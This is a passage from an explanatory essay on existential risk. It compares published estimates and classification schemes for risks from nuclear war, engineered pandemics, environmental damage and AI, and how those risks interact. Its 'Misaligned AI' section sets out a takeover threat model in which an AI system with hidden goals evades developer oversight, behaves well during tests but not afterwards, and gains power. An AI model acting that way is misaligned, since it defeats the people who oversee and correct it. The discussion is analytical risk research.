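All of this depends on the soot. The rival team that expects less of it, Jon Reisner and colleagues (2019), also predicts that it would spread less widely, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh. The dispute is about how much of a city would burn, how much soot the smoke would contain, and how much of that soot would rise too high for rain to wash it out. A famine model that takes the quantity of soot as given cannot settle these questions. If Reisner and colleagues are right, a war between India and Pakistan might do little to harvests elsewhere, and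 the death toll would be far below 2 billion.

But even the higher estimate leaves billions of survivors, so the weakest step in the path is the last one, from famine to a collapse without recovery. If there is a 10% chance of a large nuclear war in the next hundred years, Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for that period implies that about one such war in a hundred would end in extinction or a collapse without recovery. Someone who thinks recovery is almost certain should give a lower figure, however worried they are about the war.

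The chance of nuclear war has probably not been falling lately. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 were deployed on missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

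The number of nuclear warheads worldwide is down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s, but SIPRI expects it to start rising again, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while the deployment of new ones speeds up. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. The total is only a rough guide to the danger. India and Pakistan own a small share of the warheads, but in May 2025 they fought a brief conflict in which India struck Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

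Arms control has weakened over the same period. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally, but the United States did not respond, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. In May, a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure to disputes among a few states, including Iran and the United States.

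President Trump has since said that he is negotiating with Russia and China about cutting arsenals, according to Kommersant's *Трамп*. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, sees no basis yet for early disarmament talks among the three countries, the state outlet RT reported in *Рябков* (2026).

### Engineered pathogens

Infected people can carry a pathogen around the world without any change in the climate. To cause human extinction directly, though, it would have to reach almost everyone, including people in remote places, and kill or sterilise almost all of them before anyone found a way to stop it. Disease rarely drives a species extinct. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a finding that infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

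That record is a weaker guide to engineered pathogens, since their designers could aim for combinations of traits that natural selection has not produced. Leading states ran large biological weapons programmes in the past and, despite the Biological Weapons Convention, might be running secret ones now. Advances in biology are also reducing the money, skill and equipment needed for a dangerous project. Rising capability makes a terrible pandemic more likely, but the risk of extinction may not rise in proportion, because a pathogen would also have to reach the last few isolated communities, which is much harder than reaching billions of people elsewhere.

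A pandemic that causes civilisation to collapse is easier to imagine than one that kills everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes work by Gopal and colleagues (2023), in which one or more pandemic agents disrupt food, water, electricity and law enforcement until civilisation breaks down. We would still need to explain why immune or isolated survivors never rebuild. ÓhÉigeartaigh suspects that the most plausible routes to extinction combine pathogens with other causes, so part of the risk would come from interactions rather than from pathogens alone.

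Experts disagree unusually widely about the risk from engineered pandemics. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the likelihood of extinction from an engineered agent "extremely low", though they did not rule it out. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century. His definition also includes permanent collapse, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it, since few people would call 3% extremely low.

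### Misaligned AI

In the AI scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh links most directly to extinction, developers build an AI system that can act on its own and plans better than any human. Its goals differ from theirs in a way they have missed. It gets around their oversight and gains so much power that nobody can stop it. It then uses that power in a way that kills everyone or leaves people permanently without a say in their future.

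Disagreements about the probability of each step multiply into much larger disagreements about the result. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 50% each it is about 6%, and at 20% each it is 0.16%, or roughly 1 in 600. Two people who both think every step is possible can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than 200.

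Multiplying like this can also mislead, because it covers only one route. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes Ord describing another, in which people hand over more and more power to AI systems and the future gradually comes to serve inhuman values. Nobody seizes power in that scenario, and people could stop at any point, but each transfer might look worthwhile to whoever makes it.

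Evidence from AI research bears more on the first step than on the later ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that a fast-growing number of research leaders expect artificial general intelligence to be feasible within decades or even years. Sceptics who reject the first step are assuming that progress will stop before artificial general intelligence is reached. It is also possible to accept this step and still doubt the later ones.

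One reason for doubt is that failures usually appear on a small scale first. If weaker systems misbehave in ways their developers can see, the developers can fix the problem before a stronger system can do serious harm. Another is that software depends on people to run the power stations, make the chips and repair the data centres, so a system that killed those people too early would lose the power and hardware it runs on.

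Neither point is decisive. A system that plans well might behave during tests and not afterwards, in which case the small failures would never show up. Developers can also see a warning and carry on if stopping would let a competitor get ahead. A system that depends on people could pay or persuade them to do what it needs, and could wait until machines were able to replace them. Much of the disagreement is about whether the warnings will be clear and early enough for people to act on them.

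The early steps in the argument for catastrophe from advanced AI are more speculative than the physics of warming, but such a catastrophe would be more likely to be permanent than one from the other classes of risk. Survivors of a famine or plague have to contend with ruined land and lost skills. A hostile or indifferent AI system that is better than humans at planning could also anticipate their attempts to regain control and prevent them.

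In 2023 many leading technologists signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that many other research leaders consider such an outcome highly unlikely. The signatures show that people within the field share the concern, but they are little evidence of how likely the signatories think extinction is, since someone could think the risk deserves priority at 1% as well as at 50%.

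### The published estimates

Ord estimates the chance that each source will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, and his estimates cover more sources than anyone else's. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published an informal survey in 2008 in which experts on global catastrophic risk estimated the chance of human extinction before 2100. The largest survey ÓhÉigeartaigh cites on AI alone is by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), who questioned 2,778 published AI researchers.

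*Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which two groups answered the same questions. Some of the 169 participants were experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events over a few months or years. Participants debated their forecasts in teams and had incentives to persuade one another, but the two groups' forecasts ended up nearly as far apart as they began.

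| Estimate | Who answered | Question | Environment | Weapons | AI | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | One author | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Climate change 1 in 1,000; other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 | Engineered pandemics 1 in 30; nuclear war 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 6 |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Experts (median) | Human extinction by 2100 | No figure | Engineered pathogens 1%; nuclear war 0.55% | 3% | 6% |
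| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters (median) | Human extinction by 2100 | No figure | Engineered pathogens 0.01%; nuclear war 0.074% | 0.38% | 1% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Experts on global catastrophic risk | Human extinction before 2100 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | 19%, mostly from emerging or future technology |
| Grace and colleagues, 2024 | 2,778 AI authors | Extinction or an equally bad outcome from advanced AI | Not asked | Not asked | 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance | Not asked |

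AI ranks first wherever the table allows a comparison between classes. Ord's figures add up to about 10% for AI, 3.4% for weapons and 0.2% for the environment. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure were three times too high and the environmental ones three times too low, AI would still carry more than five times as much direct risk as the environment. MichaelA thinks a factor of three understates the uncertainty and that even the order of magnitude is uncertain for many of the risks. Errors that large could change the ranking of the classes.

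MichaelA was also surprised that Ord rates the risk from other environmental damage as high as that from nuclear war, and ten times as high as that from natural pandemics. The surprise is reasonable, because it is hard to see how biodiversity loss would end civilisation. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord sees continuing environmental damage as a source of unknown threats, so the figure may be an allowance for them.

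Ord's list also has two large entries that don't fit neatly into any of the three classes. Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human-made causes at 1 in 30, and the combined risk from dystopias, nanotechnology, radical scientific experiments and a few more exotic possibilities at 1 in 50. Together they come to more than 5%, more than his total for nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Some of this risk might belong to the weapons class, depending on how people used nanotechnology, but on these figures a survey of environment, weapons and AI would leave out a substantial part of the danger.

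Natural hazards provide a rough baseline. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that they have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. That is less than about 1 in 8,700 per century, so even Ord's lowest figures for the three classes are well above it. The baseline may be somewhat too low for today, because earlier humans did not depend on power grids and world trade.

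### Thorstad's objection

According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2023 that Ord's figures are too high for both climate change and engineered pandemics. The objection is easiest to assess for climate change. If no one can describe how warming would end humanity's prospects, it is fair to ask why the estimate should be 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. One answer is that the figure has to allow for mistakes and surprises, such as a feedback missing from current models. That may justify a number above zero, but it doesn't show which number, since the same reasoning could produce 1 in 1,000 for almost any poorly understood danger.

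The dispute over engineered pandemics matters more, because Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is much larger. The tournament's figures don't settle it. The experts' median of 1% covers only extinction, and adding permanent collapse would bring it fairly close to Ord's estimate. The superforecasters' median for extinction is a hundred times lower than the experts', whereas for AI and nuclear war the two groups differ by a factor of only seven or eight. Superforecasters have a better record on questions that resolve soon, though it is unclear how well that skill carries over to unprecedented events. Experts know more about the biology, but people who already fear a danger are more likely to choose to study it. Giving more weight to the superforecasters means cutting Ord's figure heavily, which would lower the total for the weapons class more than any change to the estimate for nuclear war.

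### Why the estimates are hard to compare

The estimates use different definitions of catastrophe. Ord includes a permanent dictatorship, which the tournament's question about extinction excludes. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or something equally bad, leaving respondents to decide what was equally bad. Ord's estimate also covers the hundred years to around 2120, while the tournament's question covers the period to 2100.

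The numbers also measure different things. The figure of 37.8% to 51.4% from Grace and colleagues is the share of respondents who gave catastrophe a chance of 10% or more, not the probability of catastrophe. The share varied with the wording of the question, which suggests that many respondents did not have a firm number in mind. The respondents are also experts on AI, not on whether people could stop or survive a hostile system, which depends on politics and infrastructure as much as on computing.

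The AI category is especially loosely defined. MichaelA points out that Ord does not say exactly what "unaligned artificial intelligence" includes. It might cover only systems that pursue their own goals, or it might also include well-meaning systems that make catastrophic mistakes, systems that obey a tyrant, and systems that make nuclear deterrence less stable as a side effect. If Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers all of these, some of that risk belongs to the weapons class or to the interaction between the two classes. If it covers only the first kind, Ord might put the total risk from AI higher than 1 in 10.

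Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. The people who produce them read one another's work, and two estimates that share an origin provide little more evidence than one. Ord's total of 1 in 6 is close to the 19% from the 2008 survey, but each may add little support to the other. A discussion beneath MichaelA's post raises the possibility that similar numbers reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has already seen.

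### Whether Ord's figures include indirect effects

If drought led to a nuclear war that ended civilisation, the catastrophe could be counted under climate change, nuclear war or both. Ord's estimates suggest that he counted each catastrophe only once. If the separate risks are treated as independent, they combine to about 18%, close to his stated total of 1 in 6. Counting the same catastrophes under several headings would probably have made the combined figure much higher than his total. This is only weak evidence, because Ord rounded all the figures.

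The arithmetic also doesn't show whether the drought-driven war would count under climate change or nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes Ord's conclusion about climate change as one about direct risk, which suggests that the war would count under nuclear war and that the 1 in 1,000 leaves out most of the risk that warming adds through other dangers. On that reading, someone can accept Ord's low figure and still think that climate change adds several percentage points to the total risk.

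## Grouping by vulnerability, spread and failed defences

A drought that leads to a nuclear war is hard to place in a list of risks grouped by source because the catastrophe has two sources. Researchers have proposed other ways to group risks, such as by which of the systems that keep people alive would fail, how the failure would spread around the world, and which defences should have stopped it. Some of these schemes cover every global catastrophe, and one covers only human extinction. They are generally meant to be used alongside source-based lists.

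### The system that fails

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes a scenario by the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit the damage. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the critical system is the food system, which fails because dust from the impact spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight for too long. Prevention fails because nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid.

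In this scheme, a critical system is anything whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The paper lists 45, ranging from physical conditions and the planet's chemical cycles, through human cells and organs, to ecosystems and technological systems such as food supply and health care. People die quickly if their organs fail. Losing the food system would kill more slowly, but the present population could not survive without it.

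A crop failure in one region can become a global catastrophe only if something spreads the harm. Wind and ocean currents can spread it, as can human networks such as airlines and the internet. Some threats also copy themselves, as viruses and computer worms do. A pandemic usually combines several of these mechanisms, because the virus multiplies in people who then board planes.

Avin and colleagues apply the scheme to eight scenarios: an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption, a natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen, weaponised AI, and the sudden end of a geoengineering programme. The scheme groups the asteroid, the eruption and the war together because all three could dim the sun for years and cause mass starvation. Their origins have almost nothing in common, and Torres's three classes include only the war. The scheme also places natural and engineered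 pandemics close together, since both attack the human body and spread through infected people.

The remaining scenarios have less in common. A cyberattack by the AI weapon could shut down hospitals, mines and power plants at the speed of digital communication. Ecosystem collapse would harm people through the natural systems that farming and fishing depend on. The end of geoengineering would too, because the planet would warm very quickly once governments stopped spraying the particles that had been cooling it.

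This makes it easier to notice measures that work against several dangers. The paper's main example is Denkenberger's alternative foods, which would be useful after any of the three disasters that dim the sun. Avin and colleagues warn that covering several risks isn't enough to give a measure priority, since probability, effectiveness and cost matter as well. That warning applies to alternative foods too. On the estimates given earlier, the chance of an eruption on the scale of Toba is at most about 1 in 600 per century, and a kilometre-wide asteroid impact is far less likely. Someone who puts the chance of a large nuclear war at several per cent should therefore expect most of the benefit of these foods to come from having them after a war, with the other two disasters adding only a little to the case for them.

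The scheme is weakest in how it handles failures of prevention. Avin and colleagues list such failures at every level, from an individual's short-term thinking to a lack of international monitoring. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it. Avin and colleagues leave these failures out of their table of scenarios because each scenario would split into many. The table therefore omits the distinctions a health ministry would need most, such as whether a pandemic began because a government neglected veterinary checks or because of a laboratory accident.

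### Vulnerability and exposure

A modest shock can cause a catastrophe if society is fragile enough. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, complain that the field has concentrated on single dramatic events that could kill everyone directly. Past civilisations often declined slowly and for several reasons at once, which is what the authors mean by "boring". They express risk as a product:

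existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

An earthquake does no damage where nobody lives, or where every building can withstand it. The multiplication reflects this, since the product is zero if any factor is zero. Nobody can calculate an actual value, because there is no unit for humanity's vulnerability. The multiplication is also of little use for the most extreme hazards. If a physics experiment destroyed the Earth's surroundings in space, no preparation would help, and Liu and colleagues accept that only the hazard matters in such cases.

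They sort vulnerabilities by how they came about, with categories that partly follow the law's distinctions between omission, negligence and intention:

- **Ontological** vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for food, water and air.
- **Passive** ones exist because people have failed to act. Humanity has the technology for an asteroid defence, for example, but has not deployed one.
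- **Active** ones are by-products of what people do. Farmers all over the world rely on a few staple crops, so one crop disease could do enormous damage.
- **Intentional** ones are there on purpose. Some nuclear powers keep missiles ready to launch on a warning, which strengthens deterrence but makes an accidental war more likely.

These categories are useful to lawmakers because they separate what a law can change from what it can't. For example, a law can change a government's launch policy but not the human need for food. Some placements are debatable. Liu and colleagues list misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability, although misalignment is by definition unintended.

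Liu and colleagues also worry that attention to hazards could make things worse, because a politician who has funded a vaccine factory or an AI safety research programme may feel entitled to put off harder reforms, such as building institutions that can coordinate a response to any disaster. This is a conjecture about how politicians behave, but it is a reason to study weaknesses even where a technical fix for the hazard exists.

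### Three defences against extinction

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides an extinction into three stages, each with its own defence. Prevention keeps a disaster from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive a global disaster and recover instead of eventually dying out.

| Stage | Defence | Classes of risk |
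|---|---|---|
| Origin | Prevention | Natural; unseen, accident or malicious (few people involved); latent, commons or conflict (many people involved) |
| Scaling | Response | Large (global from the start); leverage (grows in a few big steps); cascading (grows in many smaller steps) |
| Endgame | Resilience | Ubiquity, vector or agency (kills everyone directly); habitat or capability (removes the means of long-term survival) |

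The classes of origin depend on how many people take part and what they know. When a small group sets off a disaster, the risk is classed as unseen if nobody foresaw it, as an accident if the group knew of the danger, and as malicious if the group wanted the harm. When a large group is involved, the risk is latent if people create it without knowing, and a commons risk if they know about the damage but fail to cooperate to stop it. Climate change was once a latent risk and is now closer to a commons risk. At the last stage, a vector risk reaches people because they carry it with them, and an agency risk reaches them because somebody or something is hunting for survivors.

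This scheme can classify two nuclear wars differently, even though a list of sources would put both under weapons. Suppose a false alarm leads one country to launch its missiles, and the resulting nuclear winter kills everyone. This risk starts as an accident, grows by leverage because a few people's orders release a whole arsenal, and ends as a habitat risk. Now suppose a conventional war turns nuclear and some people survive, but civilisation never recovers. Centuries later, a disaster that an advanced society could easily have averted kills their descendants. This risk starts as a conflict and ends as a capability risk. Better warning systems might prevent the false alarm but would do little about the escalating war.

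The probability of extinction from a given risk is the product of three probabilities:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. For example, if there were a 20% chance that terrorists release an engineered virus this century, a 10% chance that such a release becomes a global catastrophe, and a 1% chance that this catastrophe leads to extinction, *p* would be 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

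Halving any of the three probabilities halves the result to 1 in 10,000. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how easily one could halve each probability, and warn against comparing percentage points. Cutting *c* from 20% to 19% lowers the risk of extinction by a twentieth, while cutting *g* from 10% to 9% lowers it by a tenth. Cutting *e* by one point, from 1% to zero, would eliminate the risk.

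When a defence is almost certain to fail, halving its probability of failure is usually hard. A very large asteroid strike does global damage almost at once, so planning a response would help little, and deflecting asteroids or securing food would help more. Where all three defences have a fair chance of working, a large budget should cover all of them, because each has a limited number of cheap improvements, though a small budget may be better spent entirely on one.

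The formula is correct, but *g* is easy to get wrong. It has to describe outbreaks that got past prevention, and these may be unusually hard to contain. Terrorists who can evade the police and build a working virus are probably more capable than average, and a government that failed to stop them may also be poor at managing an epidemic. Estimating *g* from ordinary outbreaks would therefore understate the risk.

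Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave out interactions between defences, such as travel restrictions that slow a pandemic but might also delay research on a treatment. They separately discuss conditions that weaken several defences at once, which they call risk factors. One disaster can also disable the protection against another. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, when two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many flights to this one that planes could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. In the war that followed a drought, the drought would be a risk factor because it weakened the defences that normally keep the peace.

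### The world as one system

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, attribute most of the danger to properties of the global system, their term for the worldwide network of economic, political, social and cultural relations and the materials that flow through it. They divide the risk into hazards, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk. Many hazards come from inside the system. For example, companies extract oil because it is profitable, and governments keep nuclear arsenals because their rivals do.

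Vulnerability here is a property of the system, while amplification is the process by which a shock grows larger than its direct impact. In March 2021 a container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If you tie them together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. World trade similarly makes up for one country's poor harvest but spreads the effects of a very large failure.

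Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. Cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles, for example, would create a danger that takes effect only if the spraying stops. Arnscheidt and colleagues apply the idea to recovery from a collapse. The industrial revolution depended on rapidly growing access to energy, but people have already used up most of the fossil fuel that is easy to reach. Survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities, but they might still find it harder to industrialise again. Burning fossil fuel today could therefore affect whether a future catastrophe is permanent, even if it plays no part in causing it.

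Arnscheidt and colleagues conclude that it may be better to say that humanity faces global catastrophic risk, in the singular, than to list separate risks. This is a useful reminder that the dangers share causes, but they acknowledge that a focus on the whole system can obscure differences in responsibility and the choices people make within it. They cite figures showing that 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of all carbon dioxide emissions to date.

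### Limits for nature and for people

Scientists don't know exactly where the thresholds in the Earth system are, so they set planetary boundaries at a safe distance from them. Research on catastrophic risk deals with uncertainty by trying to lower the probability of disaster. In *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, Baum and Handoh (2014) combine the two by aiming to lower the probability of crossing a threshold.

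Suppose a dangerous threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units of some pollutant. A strict boundary would be set at 100, and any amount above it would count as a violation. If the risk is expressed as a probability instead, a government already at 120 units can see that going to 130 would raise the chance of having crossed the threshold from 20% to 30%, and so how much it gains by stopping at 120.

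Baum and Handoh also set one boundary for the environment and another for human society. Phosphorus shows why both are needed. Farmers use it as fertiliser, and what washes off their fields feeds algae that can choke lakes and coastal waters. Baum and Handoh find that disrupting the phosphorus cycle could do great harm to nature but might not be a catastrophe for humanity. Crossing the environmental boundary matters for existential risk mainly if it would push society over its own.

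*Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* (2022) describes four possible worlds, based on whether catastrophic risk is high or low and whether planetary boundaries have been crossed. International development and disaster-reduction goals suffer in all of them except Stable Earth. According to *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, however, researchers on the two subjects tend not to engage with each other's work.

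### One pandemic under six schemes

Suppose a small terrorist group engineers a virus that takes weeks to cause symptoms and releases it at a busy airport. Passengers carry it to every continent before doctors notice, and it eventually kills everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an attack much like this one in their own work. The other entries in the table come from applying each scheme's published definitions to the same case.

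| Scheme | Classification of the attack | Easy to see | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres | Weapons | Which materials and people to watch before the release | Why the outbreak becomes global |
| Avin and colleagues | The human body fails; a self-copying virus spreads by air travel; monitoring fails | The overlap with natural pandemics | The attackers' motives |
| Liu and colleagues | The virus is the hazard; weak health institutions and dense travel are vulnerabilities; contact with carriers is exposure | Laws and institutions that left people unprotected | How likely the attack is |
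| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Malicious, cascading, vector | The points at which people could have stopped it | Which supplies and services break down |
| Arnscheidt and colleagues | A hazard from inside the global system, which air travel amplifies | How a connected world makes the outbreak worse | The terrorists' own responsibility |
| Baum and Handoh | Society crosses its boundary while the environment need not | That people can perish without an ecological disaster | Almost everything about the cause |

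Avin and colleagues classify the airline network as a spread mechanism, while Liu and colleagues classify it as a cultural vulnerability. Arnscheidt and colleagues also treat it as a vulnerability, but note that it could also be called exposure, since it turns a local outbreak into a global one. Anyone combining the schemes would need to avoid counting the network more than once.

The schemes also classify pandemics differently. Under Avin and colleagues' scheme, a natural virus would have nearly the same entry as one released by terrorists if the symptoms were the same. This makes sense for a hospital, which would need the same beds and protective equipment for both. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate the two because preventing them requires different measures. Police might catch the terrorists, but they can't stop a virus from mutating in a bat.

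Small changes to the scenario affect its classification more in some schemes than in others. If the virus spared a few thousand people who never managed to rebuild, it would still count as a weapon in Torres's framework, but its last stage would change from a vector risk to a capability risk. The remedy would also change, from shelters that keep the virus out to tools and knowledge that help the survivors start again.

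These approaches can be combined with a focus on a particular source. *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Beard, Holt, Torres, Avin and colleagues, applies several classification tools to climate change, including its indirect and systemic effects.

### Institutions and probabilities

People still group risks by source partly because this shows who is responsible for each one. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report has a separate chapter on asteroids, written by an official at the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. It is harder to think of one official who could write a chapter on the loss of sunlight, because farm ministries, volcanologists and arms negotiators would each have a claim to part of the subject. Each could reasonably assume that the others were responsible for the rest.

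Arnscheidt and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that governments set up central risk offices to take responsibility. Such an office could notice that three ministries were relying on the same grain reserve. But it would still need those ministries to act, and might have little power over them.

Probabilities are also harder to assign. A good estimate of how likely the world's food system is to fail by 2100 would require forecasters to consider war, eruptions, crop disease and other causes one by one, which means returning to a list of sources. The categories also overlap by design. A nuclear war would damage food supplies, hospitals and power grids together, so adding up the probabilities of failure for every critical system would count the same war several times. Grouping by source avoids this with a fixed order of precedence that puts each catastrophe in a single class. Using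 such an order here would hide some of the damage that this grouping is meant to show.

Arnscheidt and colleagues go further, arguing that the global system is so complex that nobody knows the full range of possible outcomes, let alone how likely each one is. If they are right, the figures for individual sources are doubtful too, since they also depend on how the rest of the world responds. Engineered pandemics are easier to put a number on than the fragility of world trade, but mostly because the question is clearer. Multiplying *c*, *g* and *e* partly helps by splitting one hard estimate into three, though someone still has to choose which risk to apply it to.

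## Kinds of interaction and what they do to total risk

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula covers one risk at a time. Total risk is the probability that at least one existential catastrophe occurs in a stated period, so estimating it means combining the separate risks. The calculation is simple if the risks from environmental damage, weapons and AI are independent, but otherwise it must account for how they affect one another.

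### Six kinds of interaction

Two risks interact when one changes the probability or severity of the other, or the ability to respond to it. Two disasters that strike in the same year don't interact merely because of the timing.

If relations between the United States and China break down, a war between them becomes more likely, and so does a race in which each country builds powerful AI systems without testing them properly. These two dangers have a *common cause*, which is the loosest kind of interaction because neither danger has to act on the other. An agreement to slow the race might leave the chance of war unchanged, whereas better relations would lower both risks.

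ASRA's *Facing Global Risks with Honest Hope* (2024), a report by a network of systemic risk specialists, traces today's crises to a very broad common cause, the rapid growth of industry, technology and consumption since the mid-twentieth century. That growth might explain why so many crises have arrived together, but it is a hard cause to act on because, as ASRA acknowledges, it also brought wealth, education and health care to millions of people.

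A *trigger* is an event that starts another catastrophe. After a failed harvest, a government might seize a dam across the border, and the neighbouring country might fight back. A better harvest would have prevented this war. Most failed harvests do not lead to wars, so a trigger only has to make the next catastrophe more likely.

In *amplified severity*, one risk makes another worse without making it more likely. A famine in one country probably doesn't change the chance that a laboratory elsewhere leaks a virus. But if the virus reaches that country, more of the people who catch it will die, because hunger has weakened them.

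In a *weakened response*, people lose the means to contain a catastrophe or recover from it. For example, if a nuclear war destroyed the main vaccine factories, a later pandemic would kill more people, even if the virus were no deadlier and the patients no weaker than before the war. Both of these interactions increase deaths, but food aid would help in the famine example and spare vaccine factories in the war example.

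In the formula from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a trigger raises *c*, the probability that a catastrophe happens, while amplified severity and a weakened response raise only *g*, the probability that it becomes global, or *e*, the probability that it then leads to extinction. A risk can also do harm before the event occurs. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes on Ord's book, quotes him as saying that the mere possibility of economic stagnation or environmental collapse could create discord or panic.

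The other two kinds of interaction come from what people do about a risk. *A remedy can lower two risks at once.* If companies that make DNA to order had to check every customer and sequence, it would be harder for terrorists to build a virus, and also for a misaligned AI system that needed a laboratory to supply the parts. *A remedy can also lower one risk and raise another, even if the two are otherwise unrelated.* Building more nuclear power stations would slow global warming but might spread the centrifuges that can enrich uranium for bombs.

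Interactions can form feedback loops, as when distrust leads two countries to build weapons and the weapons deepen the distrust. One catastrophe can also make another less likely. For example, a nuclear war that destroyed the factories making advanced chips would probably delay superhuman AI by many years.

### Risk factors and security factors

The Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *existential risk factor* defines the term, which comes from Ord, as a condition that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. A security factor is a condition that decreases that probability. The term "risk factor" is more useful when limited to conditions that raise existential risk mainly by making other risks more likely or more severe, such as a breakdown of the international order. Read literally, the definition would also include an asteroid. Ord's examples of security factors include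 peace between great powers and strong institutions for avoiding existential risks.

Ord measures a risk factor by asking how much the total risk would fall if the factor vanished. Epidemiologists similarly estimate how many deaths a country would avoid if nobody smoked, even though the death certificates list cancer or heart disease as the cause.

In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord guesses that a guarantee against war between great powers would remove about a tenth of the total existential risk over the next century. He puts that total at 1 in 6, so the reduction would be about 1.7 percentage points. This makes great-power war as a risk factor about 17 times as large as his estimate for nuclear war as a direct cause of existential catastrophe, which is 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). He attributes the difference to the cooperation that peace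 would allow and the weapons that governments would not build.

Ord guesses that climate change, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to total existential risk, which is one to ten times his estimate of its direct risk. He expects much of this to come from strain on governments, because dealing with climate change would use up goodwill and attention they could have used for other dangers.

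Ord is sceptical of stories in which two disasters together do what neither could do alone. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. Even a strong interaction may add little risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, which would make an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts the risk of such a catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000. If this is the figure without extreme warming, the chance of warming adds 1/20 × 9/10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

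But Ord also suggests that the strain from moderate climate change might raise the largest risks, such as AI, by a tenth. If the risk from AI is now 10% with that increase included, the strain would account for about 0.9 percentage points of it, about 200 times as much as in the pandemic case. This is a good reason to look first at how a risk factor affects the biggest risks.

This argument is weaker against double disasters in general, because multiplying 1 in 100 by 1 in 100 assumes independence, while people who worry about such disasters usually think one would make the other more likely. Ord accepts that a strong enough correlation would change the answer, and that few people have tried to work out detailed cases. He adds that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge think climate change is a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of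 its indirect effects.

The line between a risk and a risk factor is also open to question. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a discussion on the same forum, starts from the symmetry of correlation. If a drought makes war more likely, then learning that there is a war also makes it more likely that there was a drought. Both statements amount to this:

P(war and drought) > P(war) × P(drought)

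We therefore cannot use probabilities alone to tell which of the two is the risk factor. Events can also swap roles. A pandemic might kill most people before a war destroys what is left of civilisation, or the war might come first.

A reply in the discussion says the problem lies in defining causality. Rain would have prevented the war, but a peace treaty would not have ended the drought. This test separates cause from effect, though it doesn't give every danger a single label. Climate change can be both a direct risk and a risk factor, and the label people use often depends on the danger they are working on. For example, someone who works on pandemics is likely to treat war as an outside factor.

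### Polycrisis

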